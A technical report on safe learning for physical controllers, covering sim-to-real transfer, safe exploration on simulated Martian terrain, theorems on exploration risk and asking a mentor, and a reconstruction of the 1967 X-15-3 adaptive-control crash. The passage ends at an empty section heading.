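# Failures of learned controllers in physical systems and the case for learning with safety guarantees

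## Learned controllers and what changes when they run on a real machine

A controller is the program that turns a machine's sensor readings into commands for its motors, valves or control surfaces, usually many times a second. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote controllers by hand from equations for how the machine moves. A learned controller instead gets its parameters from data or trial and error. Learned controllers now fly racing drones and walk four-legged robots over rough ground. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026) used them to balance a 5-tonne construction loader on its two front wheels.

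Two claims motivate research on learning with safety guarantees. The first is that many real machines "would realistically fail or break before an optimal controller can be learned" by trial and error (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019, *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*). The second is that a controller that is safe in a simulator may not be safe on the machine. Either claim can be true of one machine and false of another, so the evidence has to come from individual cases.

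### The control loop

*The Mini Wheelbot* (Hose, Weisgerber and Trimpe, 2025) describes a robot that shows all the parts of the problem at a small scale. The robot is 13 cm tall and weighs 0.69 kg. It stands on the rim of one wheel, with a second wheel set crosswise at the top, and falls over without constant correction.

The robot's state is the list of numbers that describes it at one instant. There are ten: three angles for the orientation of the body, one angle for each wheel, and the speed at which each of those five is changing. An action is a pair of torques. Torque on the bottom wheel drives the robot forwards or backwards under its own weight. Torque on the top wheel tips the body sideways, because the body turns one way when the wheel speeds up the other way. The dynamics are the physics that leads from one state and action to the next state. In the notation of Schoellig, Müller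 and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, the loop takes two lines:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

u(k) = π(x(k))

Here k is the time step, x the state, u the action, w a disturbance such as a bump in the floor, f the dynamics and π the controller. The engineer chooses π but not f, which is determined by physics and never known exactly.

For balancing, π can be very simple. Hose and colleagues make each torque a weighted sum of four numbers from the state, so the whole controller consists of eight weights, which engineers call gains. If the robot pitches forwards, the bottom wheel drives forwards to get back underneath it. Engineers usually calculate gains from a model of the dynamics. But on this robot, some combinations of gains set off fast vibrations that the model leaves out, and the calculation can't easily avoid them. So the team had a search program try gains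 on the robot itself and score each attempt. Leaning and vibrating lowered the score, and a crash earned a fixed score slightly worse than that of a run that barely succeeded. After a crash, the robot used its wheels to stand itself up, and the next attempt began.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the most general form of this kind of search. In RL, the controller is called a policy. After each action, the learning program receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of future rewards, usually counting later rewards a little less.

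Schoellig and colleagues work through a standard example, a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it. The policy can push left, push right, or do nothing. The reward is highest when the pole is upright and moving slowly and the cart is near the middle. A neural network estimates Q(x, u), the total reward expected after taking action u in state x. After each step, the program adds the reward it just received to the highest estimate for the new state, compares the sum with its old estimate, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. The policy then takes the action with the highest estimate.

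That rule alone would get stuck, because the program has no experience to correct its estimate of an action it never takes. So with some probability, the program ignores its estimates and acts at random. Trying actions with unknown results in order to learn from them is called exploration. In the cart example, exploration makes the results erratic, and they sometimes get worse before they get better. An attempt fails and ends whenever the cart leaves its allowed stretch of track. Plain RL accepts such failures as part of learning and doesn't limit how many occur.

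### Adaptive controllers and learned perception

Engineers were building controllers that adjust themselves long before RL existed. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, go back to a 1957 definition: an adaptive control system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters in the direction of better performance. The demand came from aviation. High-performance aircraft meet such a wide range of conditions that one fixed set of gains may suit only a small part of it. An early adjustment rule, the MIT rule of 1958, fits on one line:

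dθ/dt = −k · e · ∂e/∂θ

Here θ is a gain, e is the difference between the machine's behavior and the reference behavior, and k is the speed of adjustment. The rule adjusts the gain in the direction that reduces the squared error. This could make a system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement of the error, so later researchers derived their rules from stability proofs. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, simulate a later design on a simple system whose damping drops a hundredfold partway through the run. The gains change rapidly when the damping drops, and the output keeps following its target.

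An adaptive controller changes its parameters by a fixed rule while the machine is running. An RL policy is usually trained over many separate attempts, with a restart after each, and its parameters are often frozen when it is deployed. Benjamin Recht's *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarizes the difference: "In adaptive control, you get one go."

Some machines combine a hand-written controller with learned perception. In such a car, a neural network trained on labelled images detects a cyclist ahead, and a rule that engineers wrote applies the brakes. If the network misses the cyclist, the car may not brake even though the rule works as intended. Such a crash is evidence about perception but has little bearing on whether a machine would survive trial-and-error learning, so it is a mistake to pool it with crashes of adaptive controllers or RL policies when arguing about learned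 control.

### What a failure costs

RL was developed in computer science on simulators that allow millions of attempts, often with no safety constraints, whereas control theory was developed for physical plants. Vernade and colleagues write that stability and safety come first in such plants and that optimality is often a luxury.

One of the loader's policies had to catch the machine in the middle of its swing onto the front wheels and hold it there. Lorentz and colleagues started some of the training attempts with the simulated loader already in mid-air, pitched 30° forward and rotating at about 35° per second. Nobody could repeatedly put a real 5-tonne machine in that position. When the simulated bucket hit the ground, the attempt ended with zero reward and another began. Restarting this way also satisfies a common assumption in RL theory called ergodicity, which holds that the machine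 can get back to any state from any other.

On the real loader, a mistake could seriously damage the machine and its surroundings. Before testing, the team bolted a bar with a roller to the back to stop the machine from tipping over, and put wheels on the bucket. They left both devices out of the simulator so that the policy could not learn to rely on them.

The first claim is therefore about the total damage done during learning, which is the number of failures needed multiplied by the damage from each. For the Mini Wheelbot the total is small, because its parts cost about $1,200, its makers built it to be rugged, and a crash results only in a bad score. For the loader, or for any machine with people nearby, it can be very large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey of real-world successes, lends the claim some support, since it reports far fewer successes from learning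 on physical robots than from direct transfer from simulation. This is only weak evidence that breakage is the reason, because learning on hardware also needs someone or something to reset the robot after every attempt, and that tedium alone could explain part of the difference.

### Three times at which a learned controller can fail

A learned controller can fail while it learns on the machine. Exploration causes these failures, and they come early, when the policy is at its worst. Training in a simulator removes this danger but creates another.

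A learned controller can fail when engineers finish training it in simulation and first run it on the real machine. The difference between how the machine behaves in simulation and in reality is called the sim-to-real gap. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out that a controller can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, and that moving such a controller to hardware can endanger the robot and anyone near it.

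The loader gives numbers for this. Its policies read the pitch angle, the pitch rate, the wheel speed and their own previous command, and they output a single number, the forward or backward position of the joystick. The team recorded an hour and a half of driving to teach the simulator how the hydraulics respond. They also used domain randomization, which means training in many simulators with varied physical parameters so that the policy tolerates the real ones. The swing-up policy succeeded in all 1,000 simulated tests. On the real machine the result depended on the angle of the loader's arm, which the policy could not sense and which the team had varied between 29° and 31° in training:

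| Arm angle | Real trials | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 28° | 11 | 11 |
| 31° | 12 | 12 |
| 34° | 14 | 11 |

With the arm at 34°, the machine overshot in three trials and came down on its bucket. Lorentz and colleagues attribute this to inertia, because a higher arm makes the swing harder to stop. The simulated and real tests are not fully comparable, since a simulated run counted as a success once the machine had pitched 30° onto its front wheels, where another policy takes over, while a real run also had to end in balance. Even so, the policy transferred very well within the range of its training, and three degrees above that range it failed about one time in five. Simulating sensor noise during training also seems to have mattered, as policies trained without it did not work reliably on the machine.

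A learned controller can transfer poorly to a real machine without crashing. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps* (2025), a policy trained with domain randomization settled faster in simulation than the other controllers tested. On the real balancing machine, it kept its balance but oscillated visibly.

A learned controller that passed every test can also fail during long service because the machine changes. Aljalbout and colleagues note that wear alters stiffness and adds play to the joints, while heat affects motors, sensors and batteries. A battery's voltage also sags under load and varies with its temperature and age. Lower voltage means less torque, so a policy can command more torque than the motor can still deliver. Simulators rarely include any of these effects. The survey explains how such failures would arise but does not count how often they do, so the evidence for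 this danger is the thinnest of the three.

### Safe sets and forward invariance

To prove anything about safety one first has to say which states count as safe. Cheng and colleagues do this with a function h that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative elsewhere, so that the safe set is

C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}.

The safe set must exclude states from which failure is unavoidable, even if they look acceptable at that instant. The loader balances at a forward pitch of about 40°, and its bucket touches the ground at 52°. If the loader passes 45° while rotating fast enough, it will hit the ground whatever its wheels do next, so a pitch below 52° is not enough to make a state safe.

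The set is not forward invariant. A set is forward invariant if, whenever the initial state x(0) is in it, every later state x(k) is too. For the loader, a forward invariant set would have to limit the speed of rotation as well as the angle, with a tighter limit on speed as the bucket nears the ground.

Forward invariance depends on both the machine and its controller, so a set that is forward invariant under one policy may not be under another. To account for disturbances, Schoellig and colleagues distinguish a robust version, in which the state stays inside the set for every disturbance up to a stated size, from stochastic versions, in which it stays inside with some probability or on average.

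### Three strengths of safety claim

A claim that a learned controller is safe may rest on a test record, a bound that holds with a stated probability, or a proof.

The strength of a test record depends on how many trials it includes and how closely they resemble later use. The loader succeeded in all twelve trials at 31°, which is a good record, but a machine that failed 22% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The trials also don't show how the loader would perform at 34°. Many RL methods can provide no stronger evidence of safety than a test record. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes three levels of safety. At the lowest, a method only encourages safety, for example by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the machine breaks a limit. This discourages violations but doesn't establish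 how many will remain.

At the middle safety level in Brunke and colleagues, the machine respects a limit with probability at least p at each time step. A controller that acts fifty times a second and has a 99% chance of respecting the limit at each step would, if the steps were independent, have less than a 1% chance of getting through ten seconds without a violation. Real steps are not independent, and the true figure could be far better, but the bound does not guarantee that. Applying the same probability to the whole run would give a much stronger guarantee, and the two are easy to confuse.

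The strongest claim is a proof that the machine never breaks the limit, given stated assumptions. These typically include that the model of the dynamics is right to within a known error, that disturbances stay below a known size and that the sensors give the true state. Probability bounds need similar assumptions, and this report uses "safety guarantee" for both. Brunke and colleagues stress that a guarantee can only come from the assumptions and structure that went into the problem. For example, a correct proof that the loader's swing-up was safe for arm angles up to 31° would not have ruled out the bucket hitting the ground with the arm at 34°.

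## The Mars rover problem: exploration assumes that every mistake can be undone

A program that learns by trial and error has to decide which untried actions to try. Many exploration methods do this by adding a reward bonus for anything unfamiliar. R-MAX, a well-known example, plans as if every action it has not tried often enough would earn the highest possible reward. If the action turns out badly, the program goes back and chooses differently next time. The proofs that such methods learn efficiently assume that it can go back.

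A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in RL, consists of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of where each action leads. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) challenged the assumption that these processes are ergodic, meaning that it is possible to get from any state to any other. Helicopter flight isn't ergodic, because a crashed helicopter can't take off again. Moldovan and Abbeel write that most physical systems "would break before any reasonable exploration has taken place".

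They support this with examples but give no count of machines. A novice pilot of a model helicopter lifts it barely off the ground and puts it straight back down. A driver who wants to practise on snow goes slowly to a wide open space first. These people learn by trial and error on the real machine, so the examples show only that careless exploration breaks machines, not that exploration in general does.

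### How small risks add up

Simple arithmetic shows why even a small risk per trial matters. If each trial destroys the machine with independent probability p, the chance that it survives n trials is

(1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.001 and n = 5,000, this is about 0.7%. Five thousand trials is a small number for RL in simulation.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the risk is constant, and that nobody repairs the machine. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the risk in each round as the chance of catastrophe given that none has happened so far. With that definition, the chance of survival is exactly (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), even if the rounds are not independent.

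The chance of surviving many trials depends on how the risk changes from trial to trial. Suppose half of all robots of some design have a hidden flaw that gives them a 0.002 risk of destruction per trial, and the other half have no risk. A robot picked at random has a 0.001 risk on its first trial, as before, but its chance of surviving 5,000 trials is about 50%. Learning can also lower the risk. If the risk starts at 0.001 and halves after every 500 trials, the machine has about a 37% chance of surviving all 5,000. Wear raises the risk, and so may a bonus for unfamiliar states, since it keeps sending the machine to places where it has no experience.

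At a crash risk of 0.001 per trial, a repairable machine will crash about five times in 5,000 trials. That is negligible for the Mini Wheelbot, which stands itself up after a crash, and other robots also survive their falls. The 0.7% chance of surviving all 5,000 trials applies only to machines that cannot be recovered after a failure.

### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as keeping a way back. The machine starts in a home state s₀ and explores with a policy πₒ. At a random time T, someone recalls it, and it switches to a return policy πᵣ. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy exists for which

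P(the machine gets back to s₀ after exploring with πₒ until T) ≥ δ.

The user chooses the safety level, δ. Requiring δ = 1 would usually be too strict, because a tiny chance of fatal bad luck almost always remains. The probability accounts for both randomness in the machine's movements and uncertainty about the world. The program represents this uncertainty as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible version of the dynamics.

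This definition applies to policies, not to states. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one pass through the same state, so no list of permitted states could separate them. They also require one return policy to work in every version of the world to which the program assigns some probability. Suppose a rover drives to a place from which the way home leads either up or left, with equal probability. A way home certainly exists, but its direction is unknown, so the trip counts as only 50% safe.

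Finding the best δ-safe policy is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known efficient general method. The proof uses one of these problems, 3SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every three-term clause in a formula contains at least one true term. Moldovan and Abbeel turn the formula into a map where the road home passes through one checkpoint per clause. Each checkpoint has three gates, one for each term, and a gate is open only if its term is true. The machine isn't given the values of the variables. It has some chance of getting home exactly when the formula has a solution, so a program that could always determine whether such a chance exists would also solve 3SAT. The problem is hard because the same variable can control gates at many checkpoints.

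They avoid the problem by restricting the search to a smaller set of policies whose safety is easier to check. Their method replaces the many possible worlds with a single world that has the average transition probabilities, and subtracts a penalty wherever the outcome of an action is uncertain. In a simple terrain model, if q is the probability that the rover can make a certain move, the penalty for trying it is

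2q(1 − q).

The penalty is zero when the outcome of the move is certain and largest when the odds are even. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the chance of return calculated this way is never higher than the true one. The program first finds the return policy with the highest guaranteed chance from every state. It then finds the policy that explores most while keeping the guaranteed chance at or above δ. Standard methods solve both steps efficiently. Because the calculated chance of return can be too low, the program rejects some safe policies. In one small example, the calculated chance of failure was twice the true one.

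### The Martian terrain experiment

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method in simulation on a 2 km by 1 km height map of Mars made from orbit. They modelled the rover on NASA's Mars Science Laboratory. Signals from Earth took 16.6 minutes to arrive, during which the rover could drive about 20 metres, so it had to choose its own path. They divided the terrain into 20-metre squares and let the rover go down slopes of up to 45° but up slopes of no more than 5°, so it could enter many craters that it could not leave.

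The rover began with the only roughly accurate orbital map and measured nearby heights more precisely as it drove. Its score was how much it reduced the map's entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the heights. Each run lasted 15,000 steps.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 |

The rover with no constraint soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than half as much as the most cautious one. A rover that used the average probabilities without the penalty did just as badly, even at δ = 0.98. The safety constraint also increased the share of the world the program explored in randomly generated grid worlds, with between 20 and 1,000 runs for each size.

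At δ = 0.70, the chance of getting through all 15,000 steps without becoming stranded could be much lower than 70%, because the program makes a new plan after every step and the safety level applies to each plan separately. The table therefore doesn't show that 0.70 is the best setting. Planning also took between 5 and 11 seconds per step with the constraint, compared with 1.6 seconds without it. That delay is acceptable for a slow rover but too long for a machine that has to correct its balance many times a second.

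The experiment strongly supports the claim that exploration methods perform badly when their users wrongly assume ergodicity. It is much weaker evidence that real machines break before they learn, because the simulated rover didn't break. Its designers had set the climbing limit at 5°, so it got stuck in a crater.

### Learning which terrain is safe

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, returned to the Martian rover with a cheaper method called SafeMDP. Moldovan and Abbeel had combined danger and the way back in a single probability. SafeMDP checks them separately. Starting from a set S of states already known to be safe, it may add only states in

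R(S) = R_safe(S) ∩ R_reach(S) ∩ R_ret(S).

Measurements so far show that every state in R_safe is above a safety threshold. Every state in R_reach is one move away from S. From any state in R_ret, the rover can get back to S without passing through a state that might be unsafe.

The program uses a Gaussian process to assess places it has not visited. This statistical model predicts the height at a point from nearby measurements and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The program then looks for safe states where a new measurement might enlarge the safe set, picks the most uncertain one, drives there by the shortest safe path, takes the measurement, and repeats the process.

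The test area was 120 metres by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares, with a hill too steep to climb in one corner and a crater in another. Each program ran for 525 iterations or until it first attempted an unsafe move. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. The comparison programs each lacked some part of the method:

| Program | Result |
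|---|---|
| Ignores the way back | Soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target |
| Ignores safety | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Moves at random | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |
| Doesn't aim to enlarge the safe set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

Checking that a rover can return is reliable only if the model used for the check is accurate. The program that ignored safety did make this check, but its model of the rover's moves treated Mars as flat, so every location passed.

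For SafeMDP, Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, the rover makes no unsafe move during the whole run and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a set accuracy. The proof assumes that the rover knows where each move leads, that the safety of the terrain changes smoothly from place to place, at no more than a known rate, and that the starting area is safe. The experiment, a successful run on one map, did not test this guarantee. The safety margins in the proof would have made the rover very cautious, so the team used smaller ones that aim at safety in each iteration. They also had to tune the terrain model to get both safety and good exploration.

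The two rover papers also cite the same NASA engineering guide for different climbing limits. Moldovan and Abbeel use 5°, the steepest slope the rover can climb without slipping, while Turchetta and colleagues use a maximum of 30° and plan with 25° to be careful. Under the lower limit, the rover would be unable to climb back out of far more of the terrain. So whether it can undo a mistake can depend on a modelling choice as well as on the machine.

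*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) drops the assumption that the outcome of every move is certain. Its method adds a state only if the rover could still return to the safe set after one move goes wrong by chance.

### Exploring with no prior knowledge

Both rovers started with information about the terrain. One had an orbital map, and the other had a safe starting area and a limit on how abruptly the terrain could change. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-action example to show why something like this is necessary. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell beforehand which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result in this case. A guarantee requires an assumption that errors are recoverable, some prior knowledge of the dangers, or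 outside help.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves what happens to an agent that has none of these and still has to learn to act as well as possible. An agent is any program that acts and receives rewards. This one never restarts, and its environment can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value still available from wherever it has ended up.

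The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose that, in a situation that keeps recurring, the agent tries some course of action a hundred times and then never again. Another possible environment would have looked the same so far, but there the hundred-and-first attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, and nothing it has seen rules that environment out, so it must keep trying that course of action.

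If one of those courses of action would destroy the agent with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. This is the same survival calculation as before, and here N grows without limit. So with probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or eventually stops getting opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

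The theorem assumes that an agent in the real environment can't get nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found a way to do so would have no reason to keep exploring. "Incapacitation" may also be too strong a word for many machines. Cohen and colleagues accept that it doesn't suit a chess program, which can't destroy itself and plays perfectly well. Much the same might be true of a factory robot inside a cage.

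An agent may not need to be optimal in every computable environment. A rover's engineers, for example, can rule out a world in which driving off the same cliff for the hundred-and-first time brings endless reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that advanced agents will face a world too complicated for the simple models in which ergodicity is plausible. But they don't recommend asymptotic optimality, and they consider it reasonable that AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by their probability, may stop exploring once the likely benefit no longer justifies the risk. The standard is also oddly lenient, since an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do would help. The theorem is therefore a good argument against demanding asymptotic optimality from a machine that can be destroyed, but it doesn't show that a machine with a limited task and some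 prior knowledge has to run the same risk.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor such as a human operator. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act, and the higher the estimate, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the action it estimates is best. Because the agent starts with only a finite amount to learn, the probability that it hands over control falls to zero, and in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

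Mentee was tested in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with traps that, once entered, gave a large negative reward forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The mentor chose about 7% of the moves. The guarantee covers long-run reward, not overall safety. The mentor has to be trustworthy, and Mentee could still destroy itself by acting on a wrong belief about a situation it has not seen.

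Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. They also show that help is enough when the mentor's behaviour is of a kind that a program could learn if mistakes were harmless, and when advice about one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. Under these conditions, the extra risk from not always asking shrinks to zero over time, and so does the rate of asking.

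The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward, without restarts. But the guarantee may take effect very slowly. For a state described by n numbers, the bound on the total shortfall compared with the mentor grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. For a state of ten numbers, like that of the Mini Wheelbot, halving the bound on the average shortfall per step would take about four million times as many steps. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything better than this bound, although a real system might do far better.

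### Weaker conditions than ergodicity

One reply is that learning doesn't need ergodicity. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) begins with a textbook definition that is even stricter than Moldovan and Abbeel's. It requires the machine to keep returning to every state, whatever fixed policy it follows. Hardly any useful machine meets that condition. A rover, for example, fails it because a policy of driving in a small circle would keep it from reaching most other states.

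Recent results rely on a much weaker assumption. If there is one best policy, they require only that every state is escapable, meaning that the machine can get from it to the states where the best policy operates. Some policies may take the machine into bad regions and keep it there, as long as a better policy could get it out. This weakens the argument from the Martian terrain. A rover that rolls down a slope it can't climb can't return to where it started, but that doesn't matter if the ground below is where it should be working, or leads there. Moldovan and Abbeel's rule would forbid such a trip, although a real rover doesn't need to return to its landing site.

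No policy can bring back a destroyed robot. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery robot that can take a slow, safe route or a direct one with a 1% risk of destruction on every trip. The average reward for a single trip is about 89 points by the direct route and 80 by the safe one, so a program that compares single trips chooses the direct route. This comparison is flawed because it assumes that every trip starts with a working robot. On the direct route, the robot would have about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 trips. Once the calculation includes the deliveries that a destroyed robot never makes, even the average total reward is higher on the safe route from the 23rd trip onwards.

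The weaker conditions therefore remove the objection only for machines that can get out when they get stuck, not for machines that can be wrecked. They also help less during learning than afterwards, because the fast convergence that Baumann and colleagues cite applies only when the dynamics are already known. During learning, it is not yet known which states the machine can escape from, and entering one to find out may destroy it.

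## The 1967 crash of the X-15-3 and its adaptive flight control system

The X-15 was a single-seat rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew between 1959 and 1968 to study flight at extreme speeds and altitudes. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet. It then climbed under rocket power, coasted over the top of its arc and glided down to land, usually within about 12 minutes. The third of the three X-15s, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in the air, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the first and only fatal accident to an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

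The MH-96 adjusted its gains by a fixed rule during each flight. It had no training phase, unlike the learned agents that now fly fighter aircraft. It had completed 64 flights before the last one, so the crash is an example of a controller with a good record failing in service, not of a machine breaking before its controller could learn. Later accounts differ on how much the adaptation contributed to the crash.

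### Why the gains had to change

The X-15 steered in the atmosphere with its tail. The two horizontal surfaces moved together to pitch the nose up or down and in opposite directions to roll the aircraft, while the rudder controlled yaw, the swing of the nose to left or right. The turning effect of one degree of deflection is roughly proportional to the dynamic pressure,

q = ½ρv²,

where ρ is the density of the air and v the speed. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), q ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. At 16 pounds per square foot, a deflection has about a hundredth of the effect it has at 1,600. A gain high enough to steady the aircraft in thin air would make it overreact lower down, and a gain that suited thick air would do very little near the top of the arc.

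The aircraft also needed more artificial damping at high speed. Without damping, the nose keeps swinging after every disturbance. Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025), in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*, calculate that natural damping falls about twentyfold between 200 and 4,000 knots, even at constant dynamic pressure.

The X-15 could fly without adaptive control. On the other two aircraft, the pilot selected the gains by hand, and Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970), judged the handling of those aircraft satisfactory to beyond Mach 6. The Air Force chose the X-15 for the MH-96 because the very wide range of conditions it flew in would test adaptive control severely.

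### How the MH-96 set its gains

The pilot used the stick to set how fast the MH-96 should rotate the aircraft. An electronic model smoothed this command into the response the designers wanted, with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The system then multiplied the difference between the model's rate of rotation and the measured rate by a gain, and used the result to move the tail. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely.

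Too high a gain makes the aircraft oscillate, because every correction arrives slightly late. At some frequency the delay is half a cycle, so the correction pushes the aircraft the way it is already swinging. The critical gain is the gain at which this oscillation neither grows nor dies out.

The MH-96 searched for this point on purpose. It raised the gain until small oscillations appeared, and backed off when they grew too large. A filter picked out the part of the signal near the frequency where the oscillation was expected, and the system compared its size with a fixed threshold:

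y = |filtered signal| − threshold.

The gain rose when y was negative and fell when y was positive. The critical gain is high where the tail has little effect and low where it has a lot, so this rule matched the gain to the air without measuring it. The drawback was that the system ran with what Lorenzo and colleagues describe as essentially zero gain margin. The gain margin is the factor by which a gain can rise before the system becomes unstable.

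In near vacuum the gains climbed to their maximum. The MH-96 switched on small rocket thrusters when the average gain passed about 90% of its maximum and switched them off when it fell below about 60%. These thrusters can turn an aircraft where there is too little air for the tail to push against.

### The record over 65 flights

NASA first flew the system on 20 December 1961. After the acceptance tests, nine pilots used it at altitudes up to 354,200 feet. They rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system in thick air and clearly better outside the atmosphere and during reentry, when its higher gain damped swings before the air pressure built up. The system also worked despite unusual changes to the aircraft. When engineers coated one horizontal tail surface with experimental heat shielding, making it an inch thicker than the other, the handling did not change.

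In 65 flights, including the last, NASA counted two persistent failures that affected performance, only one of which a pilot noticed. Technicians found eight more failed components on the ground, none of which had affected a flight. This is an excellent record of electronic reliability, but it is weaker evidence of whether the rule for setting the gain was sound.

The same report found, however, that the system did not operate near the critical gain most of the time. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all added energy to the frequency band that the filter monitored, which lowered the gain. More dangerously, large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillation, and the gain then rose past its critical value.

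On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. On one of them, the pilot made a fairly modest pitch command while the pitch gain was at its maximum. The two tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and they could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. Pitch control used all of that speed, leaving none for roll.

NASA's engineers had seen parts of this problem in ground tests. They had connected the MH-96 to a full-size working copy of the control system, with a computer calculating the aircraft's motion. Small roll commands worked well, but large ones drove the surfaces to their speed limit, and the simulated aircraft strayed from the reference model. To stop the system from shaking the tail at its natural bending frequency, the engineers also added a deep notch filter, which removes signals in a narrow frequency band. The filter delayed signals at other frequencies,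 which caused new oscillations. They accepted a compromise with lower maximum and minimum gains.

### Flight 3-65

Adams's flight was planned to reach about 250,000 feet. It carried several experiments, including a moving probe in a wingtip pod that had never operated on a high-altitude flight. The times below come from the reconstruction by Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

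| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15-3 drops from the B-52 |
| 10:31:07 | The probe's motor starts arcing at about 90,000 feet and disturbs the electrical system for almost three minutes |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports warning lights for the computer and the instruments |
| 10:31:40 | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, which goes past its intended angles; the nose starts drifting slowly to the right |
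| 10:32:28 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to direct control of the thrusters with the left-hand stick |
| 10:33:39 | He says the controls seem "squirrelly" |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into a 45° inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate at 26 degrees per second |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

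Thompson and Welsh explain how the electrical fault affected the flight controls. The noise repeatedly pushed the gains below the critical level and slowed their return. This would hardly have mattered in dense air, where even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling. At high altitude, however, the average gain kept falling below the level at which the thrusters switched off, so they were off for most of the coast over the top. Nothing in the cockpit showed Adams that they were off. Whenever he began a planned manoeuvre, they happened to have just come back on, and the aircraft responded.

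Barshi and colleagues conclude that when he took over the thrusters by hand, he probably misread an instrument that had two modes, flying as if it were in its usual mode when it was in the other. His corrections increased the yaw. According to Thompson and Welsh, by about 240,000 feet the aircraft had turned 90° to its flight path, and it entered the spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5.

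About ten seconds into the spin, the system cut off its own yaw damping. A circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope disconnected the yaw sensor whenever it read more than 20 degrees per second, and the spin was faster than that. Meanwhile, the large stick movements and rotation rates masked the signals that would normally have lowered the gains, so all the gains rose to their maximum.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet with its pitch gain still too high for the thickening air. The tail surfaces began sweeping back and forth through 20 degrees at 26 degrees per second, in a self-sustaining oscillation called a limit cycle. This left neither Adams nor the MH-96 any effective control in pitch or roll. The aircraft's undamped swings built up forces greater than its structure could bear, and the aircraft broke apart at around 60,000 feet.

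### What caused the loss

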